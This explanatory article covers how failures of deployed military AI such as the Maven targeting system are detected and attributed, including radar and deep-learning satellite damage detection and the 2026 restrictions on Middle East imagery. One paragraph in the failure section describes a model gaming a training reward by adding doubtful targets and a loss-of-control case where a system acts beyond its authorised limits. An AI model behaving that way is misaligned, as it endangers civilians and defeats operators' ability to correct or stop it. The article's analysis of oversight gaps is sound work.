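# Observing deployed military AI: how failures are detected, attributed and acted on

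## What can be observed of a deployed military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in drone video and satellite images, guide weapons, sort intelligence reports and draft plans. Some of these systems fail in use. A failure is any behaviour of a deployed system, or of the people and data around it, that its operators did not intend or would not have approved. This includes both a misread image and an officer's hurried approval of the misreading. Much of the software runs on classified networks, and many of its effects occur in places that few outsiders can visit. Anyone assessing how well it works has to infer this from the traces it leaves, such as a crater, a piece of circuit board or a line in a log.

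### The systems in use

Decision-support software gathers and ranks information for a human who decides. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform developed by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to label objects in drone footage. Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as space) now uses it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, supply and budgeting. According to Pentagon figures in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and it played a part in striking 13,000 targets during 38 days of the US war with Iran.

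The basics of how Maven works are public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them using demonstrations, interviews and Palantir documents. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and written reports on one map; US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A user checks the label, picks a target and compares the aircraft or other weapons that the software proposes by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch the result. In Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use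 Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets.

A strike results from the work of both the software and its users, and an observer can't separate their contributions by looking at the damage. The published totals don't help much, because officials credit Maven with a part in 13,000 strikes without saying how many of the targets a model found first and how many an analyst entered by hand. Tom's Hardware reports that the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military, has put the software's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, while the Iran figure works out at about 340 targets a day. Rejected recommendations don't lead to strikes, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers turn down one in a hundred or nine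 in ten.

Computer vision on drone and satellite feeds is useful well beyond targeting. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, names two functions that work. Change detection compares images of one place over time to find what has changed, and persistent monitoring follows vehicles, ships or launchers from image to image. NGA's Maven models are the current example, and they pass their detections to several other military platforms.

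An autonomous weapon is commonly defined as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that this definition includes machines that have existed for decades. Landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar emissions, all qualify. Britain's defence ministry formerly used "autonomous" only for systems that understand "higher-level intent", so it could say it had no autonomous weapons. Newer drones come closer to autonomy by using image recognition. Northrop Grumman has demonstrated autonomous target detection with its Lumberjack drone through Maven, according to DefenseScoop, though detecting a target falls short of attacking it without human instruction. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, treat autonomy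 as a spectrum.

Language models are now part of planning tools. Maven's users can question them in ordinary language, give them documents and have them look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven handles about six million pages of text a day. In MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, sources who spoke to the BBC describe staff using Claude, a model from Anthropic, and its competitors to identify potential targets and compile one-page briefs for senior officers.

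Outsiders have difficulty establishing even which model a military AI system uses. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" and that its users had started using newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC's sources said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department had been using Claude until the week before. The department made no announcement that it had stopped until the BBC asked.

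### How they fail

The simplest failure is a recognition error, in which a model labels a tractor as a tank or misses the tank. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Military Times repeats, put human analysts' accuracy at 84 per cent and Maven's at roughly 60 per cent, falling below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated official account, lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the ways Maven has helped the commands. Both accounts may be true of different models and years, but NGA gives no error rate, so an outsider cannot tell how often the current models are wrong.

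A model's accuracy also depends on where it is used. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model trained on and those it meets in use. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings from above: a model trained on images of Houston may do badly over Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. According to the paper, operators can sometimes notice the decline, but not always. The model's own confidence score is a poor warning. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. The general who described the case attributed the failure to training on the wrong data.

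A model can also work as designed with outdated data. If a database still lists a building as a barracks years after the soldiers left, a strike on it can be wrong even if every later step is correct. Early accounts explained the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, this way.

Users can also trust a system too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike that uses kinds of AI advanced militaries already have. An analyst gets three minutes to review the evidence behind one man's risk score of seven out of ten. The analyst has no time to verify the machine-translated evidence, skips the rest and confirms the score. The story doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is believable, and chat-style tools may make the problem worse. Probasco and colleagues worry that if an assistant has no clear boundaries,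 users may give it tasks that nobody has tested it on.

An enemy can also cause failures. It can jam the radio link or satellite-navigation signal that a drone relies on, or deceive the drone by putting something false in front of its camera or hiding what is there. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. At his company, an operator always commands the final strike. Pierson adds that opponents keep modifying their equipment, so a model trained on a fixed set of images soon goes out of date, while the Pentagon's approval process freezes models.

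Pursuit of an unintended goal is the hardest failure to demonstrate. Developers often train a model by rewarding a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the model can learn to raise that measure in ways they did not intend. For example, a planning tool rewarded in training for the number of targets on its list might learn to add doubtful ones. The resulting strikes would look the same as strikes caused by poor target recognition. The extreme case is loss of control, in which a system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators cannot prevent, constrain or reverse its actions.

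### Observability and the four observers

In control engineering, observability is the degree to which an observer can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. The state of a car on a straight road, for example, consists of its position and speed. An observer who records the position for a few seconds can work out the speed. If the observer records only the speed, they can work out how far the car has gone but not where it started, however long they record, because cars with different starting points give identical readings.

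The engineering definition also assumes that the observer knows the system's inputs, which people studying a military AI system from outside usually don't know either. They may have excellent pictures of the crater left by a strike, but not the image that the model processed or the database entry that a planner relied on. So a system that is fairly observable to one party can be almost opaque to another.

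The operator, meaning the armed force that uses the system, has the most evidence: the inputs, the labels and scores, the record of who approved what, and usually video of the strike. It does not necessarily examine this material. Pierson finds limited doctrine for handling confidence scores or audits. Military Times, citing Politico, reported that early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut Central Command's civilian-casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

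A supplier knows how it built its model and how the model performed in tests, but it may learn almost nothing about the model after delivery. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys them. The company was contesting its designation as a supply chain risk, which followed its refusal to lift limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so it had an interest in appearing to have no control. But the government, which had the opposite interest, abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling. The court still upheld the designation, partly because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates.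 Being able to send updates does not show that a supplier receives telemetry, the data a system records or sends about its own state and actions.

The adversary is present where the weapon lands, so it often knows what was at the site and can collect the wreckage and record the radio traffic. It can also put out decoys and watch how the drones respond, which is close to running an experiment. However, it has a strong incentive to publish selectively. The outside public, including journalists, researchers and human-rights groups, works from satellite images, posted video, official statements and leaks. Open-source investigation uses only material that anyone can obtain.

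The usual reach of each observer is roughly as follows, though a leak, a spy or a captured drone can change almost any cell.

| Trace | Operator | Supplier | Adversary | Outside public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage at the site | Yes, mostly from the air | Only in other people's images | Yes, on the ground | Yes, in satellite images and posted video |
| Who and what was really there | Often uncertain | No | Yes, if it holds the area | Sometimes, from residents and public records |
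| Wreckage | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | In photographs |
| Radio signals to and from the weapon | Yes | No | Yes, though encryption may hide the content | Seldom |
| Input images and target records | Yes | If the operator shares them | No | By leak or official release |
| Model's labels and confidence scores | If the log keeps them | If the operator shares them | No | By leak or official release |
| Who approved the strike, and how fast | If the log keeps it | No | No | From insiders' testimony |
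| Training data and test results | In part | Yes, for its own model | No | A few selected figures |
| Orders and intentions | Yes | No | By interception or inference | By inference |

### One strike, from event to action

Suppose an army sends drones over a country where they have not flown before. One evening, a model analysing a drone's video feed labels a vehicle beside a barn as a rocket launcher, with 91 per cent confidence. The vehicle is a drilling rig that three men are using to sink a well. The operator has forty seconds to decide, sees a long tube on a lorry and approves the attack. Enemy jamming then cuts the link, and the drone flies the last kilometre using its own image recognition, hits the rig and kills the men. The event combines a recognition error, a probable distribution shift, a hurried approval and jamming that was presumably meant to prevent the strike.

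Which traces survive depends on luck and on choices somebody made months earlier. A burnt rig and a motor with a serial number remain at the farm, and a neighbour may have filmed the smoke. The army's servers hold the label, the score and the time of approval. The last seconds of video are lost because the link was down and the drone's memory burned. If the log's designers chose to save the label without the image, nobody can ever rerun the model on what it processed that evening.

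A failure can stay hidden even when every trace of it survives, because the people who know about the mistake and the people who hold the record of the decision are on opposite sides of a front line. This is probably the usual situation in a war. For example, an operator sees a vehicle on fire where the army expected a launcher, and the log entry is "launcher destroyed", so the army's records show a successful strike. The neighbours know that the vehicle was a drilling rig, but they have never heard of the log, and the phone network may be down.

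Suppose a military drone strikes a drilling rig and a neighbour's video gets out. Actor attribution means establishing whose drone it was, which may be impossible if both armies buy the same motors. Causal attribution means establishing why the drone struck the rig, but the burnt metal is equally consistent with an incorrect label, a careless approval and several other causes. Intent attribution means establishing whether the commander meant to kill a drilling crew. A serial number might identify the drone's owner in an afternoon without showing why it struck the rig or what the commander intended.

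Action is what someone with authority does next, such as suspending the model, retraining it on pictures of drilling rigs, giving the operator more than forty seconds or compensating the families. Under official policies, commanders are supposed to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves, but a commander must first accept that it did. The army may dismiss the video as propaganda. It may accept the video and discipline the operator, but then the same model flies again the next evening. Or its engineers may know that the model confuses rigs with launchers, and the unit may keep flying it because it has nothing better.

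## Detecting damage from satellites, by people and by machine

Outsiders might first see the burnt drilling rig at the farm as a dark smudge in a satellite image. Satellites pass over places that journalists and inspectors can't reach, and in the first days after a strike their images are often the only evidence that doesn't come from either army. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator quoted in CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), puts the critical period at 24 to 72 hours, when the two sides still dispute what happened.

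### What optical and radar satellites measure

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a gap in the clouds. Much damage research uses images from the WorldView satellites, whose pixels each cover roughly 0.3 to 0.8 metres of ground. At that resolution, an analyst can make out a hole in a roof or a burnt-out lorry. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images have 10-metre pixels, which are too large for an analyst to make out a lorry. Internazionale relays an example from Joseph Clark of the Economist about the massacre at Al Fashir in Sudan. Sharp commercial images could document it, but the people and the blood on the streets would have been a blur in the free ones.

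Planet Labs, an American company, runs more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the world's land once a day, according to CJR. BlackSky, a competitor, says in Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors* that it photographs selected places up to 15 times between dawn and dusk. Sentinel-2 returns to the same place every five days. Clouds make usable images less frequent than all of these figures suggest. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Ballinger, 2024) cites NASA data showing an annual cloud fraction above 60 per cent in many parts of Ukraine. The same paper puts the price of a single set of sharp images of the whole country at more than $13 million.

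A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends microwave pulses towards the ground at an angle and records the strength of the echo from each patch. It works day or night and through cloud. A wall and the street in front of it form a corner that can send a strong echo straight back, while rubble scatters the pulse in many directions. Some commercial radar satellites resolve details smaller than a metre. The free Sentinel-1 images have 10-metre pixels, and each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days.

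Radar images are hard to read without training. In February 2022 Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, used them to spot Russian armoured vehicles lining up on a road near Belgorod. Lewis told reporters that the invasion of Ukraine was a day or two away. The reporters thought the image looked blurry and didn't use it, Photonics Focus reports.

Someone also has to identify the damage in the images. The European Union's Copernicus emergency service orders new images after a disaster and produces damage maps within a few hours (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*). Experts still make most of those maps by eye. One person can grade at most 100 buildings an hour, according to an estimate cited in *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery*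 (Gapp, Henry and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, one analyst would need more than a year of full-time work to grade the roughly 229,000 buildings in Gaza. In the Iran war, American companies often delayed or withheld images at their government's request.

### A radar test, step by step

Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer in geocomputation at University College London, designed the pixel-wise t-test to find war damage in free images without training data. The test runs on Google Earth Engine, a cloud platform for satellite data, and anyone can download the code.

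The user draws a box around a city and enters the date when the war began. The software gathers two stacks of Sentinel-1 images, one from the twelve months before that date and one from a month or two in the period of interest. The software's project page, *Pixel-Wise T-Test*, gives an example for Gaza that compares the year before 10 October 2023 with July 2024. The reference period is long because radar echoes also change for ordinary reasons such as rain, parked cars and leaves on trees.

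The next step is to clean the images. Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026), who rebuilt the method at the Military University of Technology in Warsaw, describe this step in detail in *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series for Conflict-Related Urban Damage Mapping*. They keep images from a single orbital track, so that the radar views each building from the same angle every time. They then filter out speckle, the grainy noise in all radar images, and convert the echo strengths to logarithms.

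For each pixel, the software calculates

$$t = \frac{\left|\bar{x}_{\text{after}} - \bar{x}_{\text{before}}\right|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s^2_{\text{before}}}{n_{\text{before}}} + \dfrac{s^2_{\text{after}}}{n_{\text{after}}}}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average echo in a period, $s^2$ is its variance (how much the echo fluctuates from image to image) and $n$ is the number of images. The top of the fraction is the size of the change. The bottom is roughly the change that ordinary fluctuation would produce. The vertical bars discard the sign, because a collapse can strengthen or weaken the echo, depending on how the building stood relative to the satellite.

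In an invented example, a house's echo averaged −8 decibels over 30 images before the war and −11 over five images afterwards, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. Dividing the change of 3 decibels by the denominator, about 0.7, gives a *t* of about 4.3. A busy lorry park might show the same drop but have a standard deviation of 4 in both periods. Its *t* would be only about 1.6, because swings of that size are normal there. Sentinel-1 records each echo in two polarisations (orientations of the radar wave), and the software keeps the larger *t*.

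This produces a map of *t*-values. The software smooths the map slightly and overlays building outlines that Microsoft extracted from high-resolution satellite images. It then averages the *t*-values of the pixels inside each outline and classifies a building as damaged if its average is above a chosen threshold.

A low threshold catches more damaged buildings but flags more intact ones. Statisticians would often set it so that an unchanged pixel exceeds it 5 per cent of the time, which means thousands of false alarms in a large, mostly intact city. Ballinger instead compares many thresholds against buildings that people have already labelled and picks a good compromise. This works for a published test, but an investigator in a new war has no such labels and must use a threshold chosen for an earlier war.

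### How often the radar map is right

Ballinger tested the method on 633,199 buildings in 12 cities across Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq. The reference data came from UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre, whose analysts mark damaged buildings by hand in sharp optical images. Any building without a mark counts as intact, although an image taken from directly above may not show a blown-out wall.

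One standard score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged building has a higher *t* than a randomly chosen intact one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ballinger reports 0.88 for Ukraine and 0.81 for Gaza. Scores were lower for the Syrian and Iraqi cities, probably because fighting had already damaged them during the reference period.

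Two other measures matter more to anyone using the map: precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of damaged buildings that the detector finds. With one threshold for all 12 cities, recall was 73 per cent and precision 40 per cent, weighted by building area. The F1 score, the usual way to combine the two, was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Half of the false alarms lay within 31 metres of a damaged building, and 27 per cent within 10 metres. Pixel size explains part of this, as about a quarter of the buildings are smaller than one Sentinel-1 pixel. Some of the false alarms may be real damage, because Ballinger's images run for two months after the one the UNOSAT analysts used, and shelling continued during that time. The method is better at finding damaged areas than individual damaged buildings, and its F1 rises to 0.79 when it only has to identify which 500-metre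 squares contain any damage.

Ballinger's project page now lists results for 23 places. Five of them show how much the answer depends on the city.

| Place | Buildings | Share damaged | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | 228,728 | 57% | 0.83 | 70% | 88% |
| Raqqa | 24,689 | 45% | 0.76 | 63% | 89% |
| Mosul | 137,794 | 12% | 0.75 | 35% | 50% |
| Kharkiv | 107,976 | 0.85% | 0.84 | 30% | 28% |
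| Kremenchuk | 27,497 | 0.11% | 0.93 | 2.7% | 2.8% |

Kremenchuk has the best AUC of all 23 places and nearly the worst precision. About 30 of its buildings were damaged, and a detector can rank those well above the typical intact building while still ranking hundreds of other intact buildings higher. The page also gives Kremenchuk an accuracy of 98.8 per cent, slightly less than a map showing no damage would have scored. Precision can be high even where there is little damage. Bucha, with 1.6 per cent of its buildings damaged, had a precision of 98 per cent. If the page weights results by building area, as the paper does, a few large damaged buildings may account for much of that figure.

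Ślesiński and colleagues tested their version on 75,825 of the same labelled buildings, in seven Ukrainian cities, and got a mean AUC of only 0.657. For Kramatorsk they report 0.73, while Ballinger's page reports 0.88. They noted that their version was more conservative than the published ones but did not explain why. Two teams therefore got different results from nominally the same test on the same buildings, which is a reason to ask exactly which code produced a damage map before relying on it.

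### Deep learning in an unfamiliar city

The alternative is to train a neural network on pairs of before-and-after images that people have labelled. Most such models learn from xBD, a public collection that covers 19 natural disasters but no wars, with a large share from the United States.

Gapp and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, trained a recent network on xBD and on computer-generated scenes, then tested it on 5,075 buildings that they had labelled by hand in six areas of Ukraine. Their main score, which combines finding the buildings with grading the damage, was about 0.8 on xBD images held back from training and between 0.30 and 0.48 in the Ukrainian areas. The network still located buildings fairly well. It failed mostly at grading the damage, where its score fell from about 0.76 to between 0.17 and 0.42.

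Further training on local examples recovered much of the loss. After the team trained the network on five of the Ukrainian areas and tested it on the sixth, the combined score rose to between 0.41 and 0.67. The lowest score came from Hostomel and Irpin, where a cluster of small metal-roofed industrial buildings looked unlike anything in the training images. Separately, the team labelled just 12 buildings per damage grade, which took about half an hour, and the grading score in Mariupol rose from 0.13 to 0.49. Some individual grades got worse even as the averages rose. In Rubizhne, training on the other areas improved the network's results for every other grade but lowered its F1 for destroyed buildings from 0.76 to 0.43.

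Earlier work on Syria found the same weakness within one country. Ballinger recounts a 2021 study by Hannes Mueller and colleagues in which a network trained only on Aleppo scored an AUC of 0.58 in Raqqa, while one trained on Raqqa scored 0.87. Even very simple models perform worse in unfamiliar cities. Ślesiński and colleagues combined the radar test with AlphaEarth, Google's set of numerical summaries of satellite data. A fixed mixture of the two reached a mean AUC of 0.676. A small trained model reached 0.686 when it had labels from the same city, but 0.614 in a city outside its training data. An October 2026 review of the field by Cioppa and colleagues still lists unseen events and regions as an open difficulty.

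*Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports the more worrying result for anyone looking for a targeting system's mistakes. Earthquakes and storms usually damage whole neighbourhoods, so a model can score well on xBD by judging a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. To find out whether models do this, the team at Wuhan University moved images of buildings, pixel for pixel, into different surroundings and tested nine models on them. With floods excluded, the models labelled 73 to 87 per cent of intact buildings as damaged when the buildings were placed in a damaged neighbourhood. All nine models also missed between a third and a half of the real damaged buildings that stood among intact ones.

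A single strike on a wrongly identified target leaves that second pattern, one destroyed building among intact ones. Guo and colleagues built an add-on that makes detection models give more weight to the building itself, and it cut the errors caused by damaged surroundings by 40 to 69 per cent. On artificial images of isolated damage, it raised the detection rate from 1–6 per cent to 13–39 per cent, so even the improved models missed most of the damage.

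Satellite images can also change for reasons other than damage, such as a new warehouse or a cleared site. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) addresses this with a dataset whose six categories separate damage from construction. Damage detection has been checked less thoroughly elsewhere. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, applied a Sentinel-1 damage tool to Iran and the Gulf in 2026, but Ballinger's validation data includes no cities in either place.

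### Why most alarms can be false

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 buildings, strikes have hit 1,000. A detector finds 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Hit | Not hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| No alarm | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 alarms, about 14 per cent, are correct. The share is low because intact buildings outnumber damaged ones by 99 to 1, not because the detector is especially bad. If strikes had damaged 20,000 buildings, the same detector would raise 16,000 true alarms and 4,000 false ones, so 80 per cent would be correct. Mueller and colleagues had this problem in Syria. *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022) reports that their method had an AUC above 0.9 but an average precision of just over 0.42 on a sample where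 damage was as rare as in reality.

Cross-checks raise the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose an analyst looks at a sharp image of each flagged building, confirms 90 per cent of the real hits and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the false alarms. That leaves 720 true findings and 99 false ones, so 88 per cent are correct. At 100 buildings an hour, the check takes about 58 hours, while checking the whole city would take 1,000. Ballinger recommends using the radar test this way, to direct people to places that deserve a closer look.

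A second automatic detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. If its errors are as frequent as the first detector's but unrelated to them, 640 real hits and about 248 false alarms pass both tests, and 72 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. But if half of the first detector's false alarms are building sites or neighbours of real ruins, and the second detector flags those too, nearly 2,500 false alarms remain and only about 21 per cent of the alarms are correct. Every check also discards some real hits. Requiring a geolocated video, for example, excludes any strike that nobody filmed.

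Investigators routinely combine whatever sources they have. BlackSky uses heat readings from American weather satellites to decide where to point its cameras. Lewis's group checked the convoy near Belgorod against a TikTok video of the vehicles and then against Google Maps, which showed a traffic jam on the road to the border at half past three in the morning. In 2026 Washington Post reporters compared images of damage to American bases released by Iran, a source with an obvious interest, with older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones. They concluded that the Iranian images appeared genuine. CJR reports that they counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites. Ten of the structures did not appear in Iran's images.

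That kind of check matters more now that satellite images can be faked. Internazionale reports that a Google Earth feature generated fake images for the open-source researcher Henk van Ess, including one of a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater beside it. Google withdrew the feature after criticism.

### What is known about military image recognition

Armed forces run similar software on better images but publish far less about its errors. Their task is also harder in that it can require finer distinctions. Pierson notes that an intelligence analyst often needs only "tank" or "truck", whereas someone choosing a target may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian tanks that look much alike. Training software to do this requires finely labelled images, which are hard to obtain and which secrecy rules often keep from developers.

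An outsider can't work out how many false targets a system proposes from a single accuracy percentage, such as the old 60 per cent figure for Maven. Suppose a region contains 50 rocket launchers and 50,000 lorries, and a model finds every launcher but mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It will flag 50 launchers and about 50 lorries, so about half of its proposed targets will be wrong. Estimating the real number of false targets would require the false-positive rate and the number of harmless vehicles the model examined, and neither is public.

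The civilian results make it likely that military models also lose accuracy in a new theatre. How much they lose is harder to guess, because military users can combine several sensors and collect fresh images at will but, unlike people mapping earthquake damage, they face an opponent who is trying to deceive the model.

### Damage without its cause

Even a perfect damage map would show only effects, such as a crater, a fire or a row of vehicles that had disappeared since the previous image. It would date an event only to the interval between two images, which may be a few hours with a commercial constellation and 12 days with Sentinel-1.

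The drilling rig beside the barn would probably not be visible at 10-metre resolution. In a sharp optical image it would appear as a blackened frame on a lorry chassis, and an experienced analyst might recognise the remains of a drill. The image wouldn't show whether an AI model had any part in the strike.

Analysts are used to inferring what they can't photograph. Lewis has never seen a nuclear weapon in a satellite image and instead studies the surrounding factories and bases, which grow or change shape when a weapons programme does. A targeting model leaves much less visible evidence. Its servers could be anywhere, updating it requires no construction, and the officer who has forty seconds to approve a strike is indoors, where satellites can't see.

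## Who decides which satellite images the public sees

Even when a satellite has photographed the damage, the public sees the picture only if its owner releases it. The two major American suppliers, Planet Labs and Vantor (formerly Maxar), both restricted their images of the Middle East in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The American government eventually asked Planet for the restriction.

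### From a four-day hold to a blackout

Images came out quickly in the first days of the war. On 2 March CNN showed a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack. Early images also helped reporters establish that the strike on the Minab school was probably American. Many of these images came from Planet, according to CJR.

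On 6 March Planet put a 96-hour hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. A few days later it extended the hold to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) dates the customer notice of this extension to 9 March, while CJR dates it to 11 March. At the time, Planet denied that any government had ordered the change. In The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, a Planet spokesperson says the company made the decision itself after consulting experts inside and outside government.

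That account changed on 4 April, when Planet emailed customers that the US government had asked all satellite-image suppliers to withhold images of the region indefinitely (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Planet would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. The hold covered images taken since 9 March, including those already past the 14-day delay. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, told Gohd (2026), in *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that images of such a large region had apparently never been withheld before.

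In early July Planet reopened part of its archive, restoring more than 250,000 images of about 800 sites in Iran, according to a BBC report that Cedar News carried in Arabic as *صور أقمار صناعية تكشف للمرة الأولى حجم الأضرار في المنشآت النووية*. The satellites had kept taking pictures during the blackout, so it delayed the evidence but did not destroy it. The images showed more than 60 structures badly damaged or destroyed at one military base south of Isfahan. New images of Iran also began to appear. Later that month Al Jazeera's *إثر ضربة أمريكية.. صور أقمار صناعية ترصد أضرارا في مطار إيرانشهر بإيران* used Planet images from 8 and 9 July to locate about four points of damage at Iranshahr airport.

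Some evidence loses much of its use when it arrives late. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Іран почав відновлювати "ядерку" згідно із супутниковими знимками*, CNN found in the newly available images that Iran had been repairing sites where it may have stored enriched uranium. Concrete mixers had appeared there while a memorandum between Washington and Tehran was in force. By the time journalists could ask whether the work broke the agreement, the two sides were already fighting again.

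### What remains restricted

The July release covered only Iran. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) said in its headline that Planet had restored "Middle East" imagery, but Planet told the BBC that the delay and the case-by-case releases would continue elsewhere in the region. The BBC named Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza among the places affected.

In November Ollie Ballinger, who designed the radar damage test, and the journalist Zach Toombs described the restrictions in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), a New York Times opinion video. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), they found that the limits still covered Gaza and southern Lebanon and that Planet had only partly restored access. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают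 съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on 2 December that companies were still limiting access, but it probably isn't independent confirmation, because it cites the New York Times and repeats much of the same material.

Vantor describes its limits as its own policy. In wartime it may restrict who can order new images or buy old ones of areas where American or allied forces operate, or of areas an enemy is targeting. Vantor said in March that it wouldn't delay the images of Iran that it gives to journalists, but that it had never given them pictures of American or allied forces. CJR reports that Vantor's occasional releases from the Gulf stopped within days.

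The European Union has also delayed the release of its free images, which many researchers had turned to instead. On 13 July the foreign ministers of all 27 member states approved a one-day delay for Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data on the Middle East, after an American diplomatic request in May. Publication normally takes a few hours, according to LB.ua's *ЄС затримує оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через війну* (2026). A day's delay hardly affects a radar damage map built from weeks of satellite passes, but it matters more to a reporter checking a claim about last night's strike.

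| Supplier | Area | Restriction | Stated basis | Latest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | Most of the Middle East outside Iran, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza | Delay, with case-by-case release | US government request | July for the full list; November for Gaza and southern Lebanon |
| Vantor | Parts of the Middle East, and US and allied bases | Limits on who can order or buy images | Company policy | November |
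| EU (Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2) | Middle East | One-day delay | Ministers' decision after a US request | 28 July |

Other places may also have gaps. A New York Times investigation in July found similar blank areas at Edwards Air Force Base in California and in Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan, according to Рудич (2026), in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*.

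### Shutter control, and why a request is enough

Since 1992 every American company that operates commercial imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). CJR explains that these licences include a provision called shutter control, which lets the government order a company to withhold images on national security grounds. Such an order largely avoids the First Amendment challenge that a newspaper could bring if the government ordered it not to print a picture.

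The government has never formally invoked shutter control. A 2020 rule change made the power harder to use, because any restriction must now cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. In making that change, the government acknowledged that foreign satellites can produce much of the same data.

Those limits apply only to orders. On 10 March, according to SpaceWar, Planet's newest available images were four days old across a zone running from Egypt to the Gulf states, Turkey and Djibouti. If the government had ordered an indefinite blackout of even part of that zone, it would probably have struggled to show that this was the shortest restriction necessary, but it could request one without having to justify it.

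Companies have strong reasons to agree even if no official threatens them. Рудич, citing the New York Times investigation, reports that American defence and intelligence agencies supply up to 59 per cent of revenue at some satellite companies. This is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, and it grew by more than half in 2025. Ballinger says any pressure from the government carries weight because "the American government is their biggest customer". The licence adds to the pressure. According to ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026), suppliers set up their own restrictions to avoid penalties.

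Planet told customers that the government had asked all suppliers to withhold images, but Vantor told Reuters that the government hadn't contacted it. Vantor already refused to distribute images of American and allied bases, so officials may have seen little need to ask. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is following its own policy or anticipating what its main customer wants.

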